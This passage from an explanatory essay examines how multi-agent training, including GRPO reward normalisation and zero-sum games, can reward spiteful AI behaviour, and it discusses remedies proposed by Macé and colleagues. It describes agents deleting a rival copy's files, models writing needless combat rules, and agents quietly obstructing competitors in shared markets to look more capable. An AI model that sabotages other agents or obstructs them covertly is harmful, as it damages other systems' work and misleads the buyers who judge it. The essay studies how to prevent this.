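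Sharing also fails if the trainer then compares the same agents with one another. In the earlier example, two copies score 1 and 0 after one deletes the other's files. If each keeps three-quarters of its own score and receives a quarter of the other's, the deleter gets 0.75 and the victim gets 0.25. GRPO then subtracts the average of 0.5 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.25, so the deleter's advantage is still +1.

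| How the trainer scores the deleter | No sharing | A quarter shared |
|---|---|---|
| Against its victim, with GRPO | +1 | +1 |
| Against a fixed standard of 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The same is true in larger groups. As long as every agent keeps more than 1/*n* of its score, sharing within the group shrinks all the differences between scores by the same proportion, and GRPO's division cancels the change. A trainer who wants sharing to discourage harm has to compare the agents with something outside the sharing group.

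Agents may also cooperate more if they can see how others fare, even when the goal stays the same. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs to play Gathering, with ten agents all running the same program, and revised them after seeing the results. Models that saw only the average reward wrote elaborate rules for combat. Those that also saw measures such as equality and peace wrote programs that divided the map into territories and did not fight.

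The peaceful programs collected about as many apples as the others. But fighting had no competitive benefit, because all ten agents ran the same program and the model received their average score. The combat rules show that a model may try harmful tactics even when its reward doesn't favor them.

### Changing the tasks

Sharing rewards can't make a zero-sum game cooperative. Suppose the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. If each gives the other a quarter of its reward, they end up with +0.5 and −0.5. If each gives half, both end up with 0 and neither has a reason to try to win. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same abilities.

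In a negotiation game, for example, the trainer could reward each player for the value of what it obtains, rather than for doing better than the other. Players would still have to bargain, but would gain from finding a deal that suits both. Games whose main skill is beating an opponent are harder to replace. The Pong players that shared every loss had no reason to learn to attack.

Macé and colleagues would also remove games like the earlier one in which each player insists or yields, because these can reward a reputation for spite. For models that learn from people, they suggest filtering out spiteful examples and telling the people who provide demonstrations what to avoid. They would also search for situations that provoke conflict, then penalise spiteful behaviour in those situations.

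Penalising spite requires a way to recognise it, and Macé and colleagues say this needs better definitions and tests. They want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, since others might exploit agents that never do. An agent that punishes to deter cheating may act like one that enjoys punishing until punishment no longer deters anyone.

### What would be lost without competition?

Competition can bring out work that a fixed standard would not. In *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), participants created images and reviewed one another's for display in exhibitions. Competition made the images more innovative and varied, but made the reviews less fair and reduced agreement between reviewers. The experiment had 144 participants, according to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, by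 one of the researchers.

This is a good reason to keep some competition, but not to let competitors judge each other. If reviewers had not competed with the people they reviewed, much of the innovation might have remained without the reason for unfair reviews, though the experiment did not test this. Self-play has a similar benefit in AI training because the opponent improves along with the model, but it added little to the scores of Li and colleagues' small model.

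Some safety methods need opponents. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides which is more convincing. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, which may help a judge who couldn't find them alone. Macé and colleagues would keep zero-sum training where such methods depend on it. A developer can still limit how debaters win, for example by denying them access to each other's files.

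A more serious objection is that others could exploit an agent they know to be harmless. In the game of insisting and yielding, for example, an opponent will insist if it expects the agent to yield. Macé and colleagues accept that an AI system that shares human values might get worse deals from hostile systems if it seemed less spiteful.

They expect this effect to be small. Other agents may not know what shaped the system's preferences, or may have committed to a strategy regardless of those preferences. Reducing spite also probably matters most if efforts to give AI systems good values fail, in which case the exploited system would not share human values anyway. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

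The first reason seems weakest for widely used models, because anyone can test such a model thousands of times before negotiating with it to learn how it responds to threats. But an agent can resist exploitation without wanting others to fail. It could refuse bad offers, and punish cheats only when punishment is likely to change their behaviour. This would protect it from most opponents that respond to incentives.

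Even if the agents are never ranked in training, a company that needs one agent will choose the one that seems best, much as outsiders might merge Oesterheld's two rankings. Testing each agent separately would give none a reason to harm another. But agents from different developers may later work on the same websites or bid in the same markets, where an agent that quietly obstructs the others could look more capable and win more customers.

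The pressure from buyers is probably weaker than the pressure from training. A training run can reinforce a harmful tactic over thousands of attempts, while buyers choose among relatively few models and judge them on many other things, including whether they cause trouble. Pressure from buyers would be strongest in a market with two leading developers, because each would gain most of the customers the other lost.
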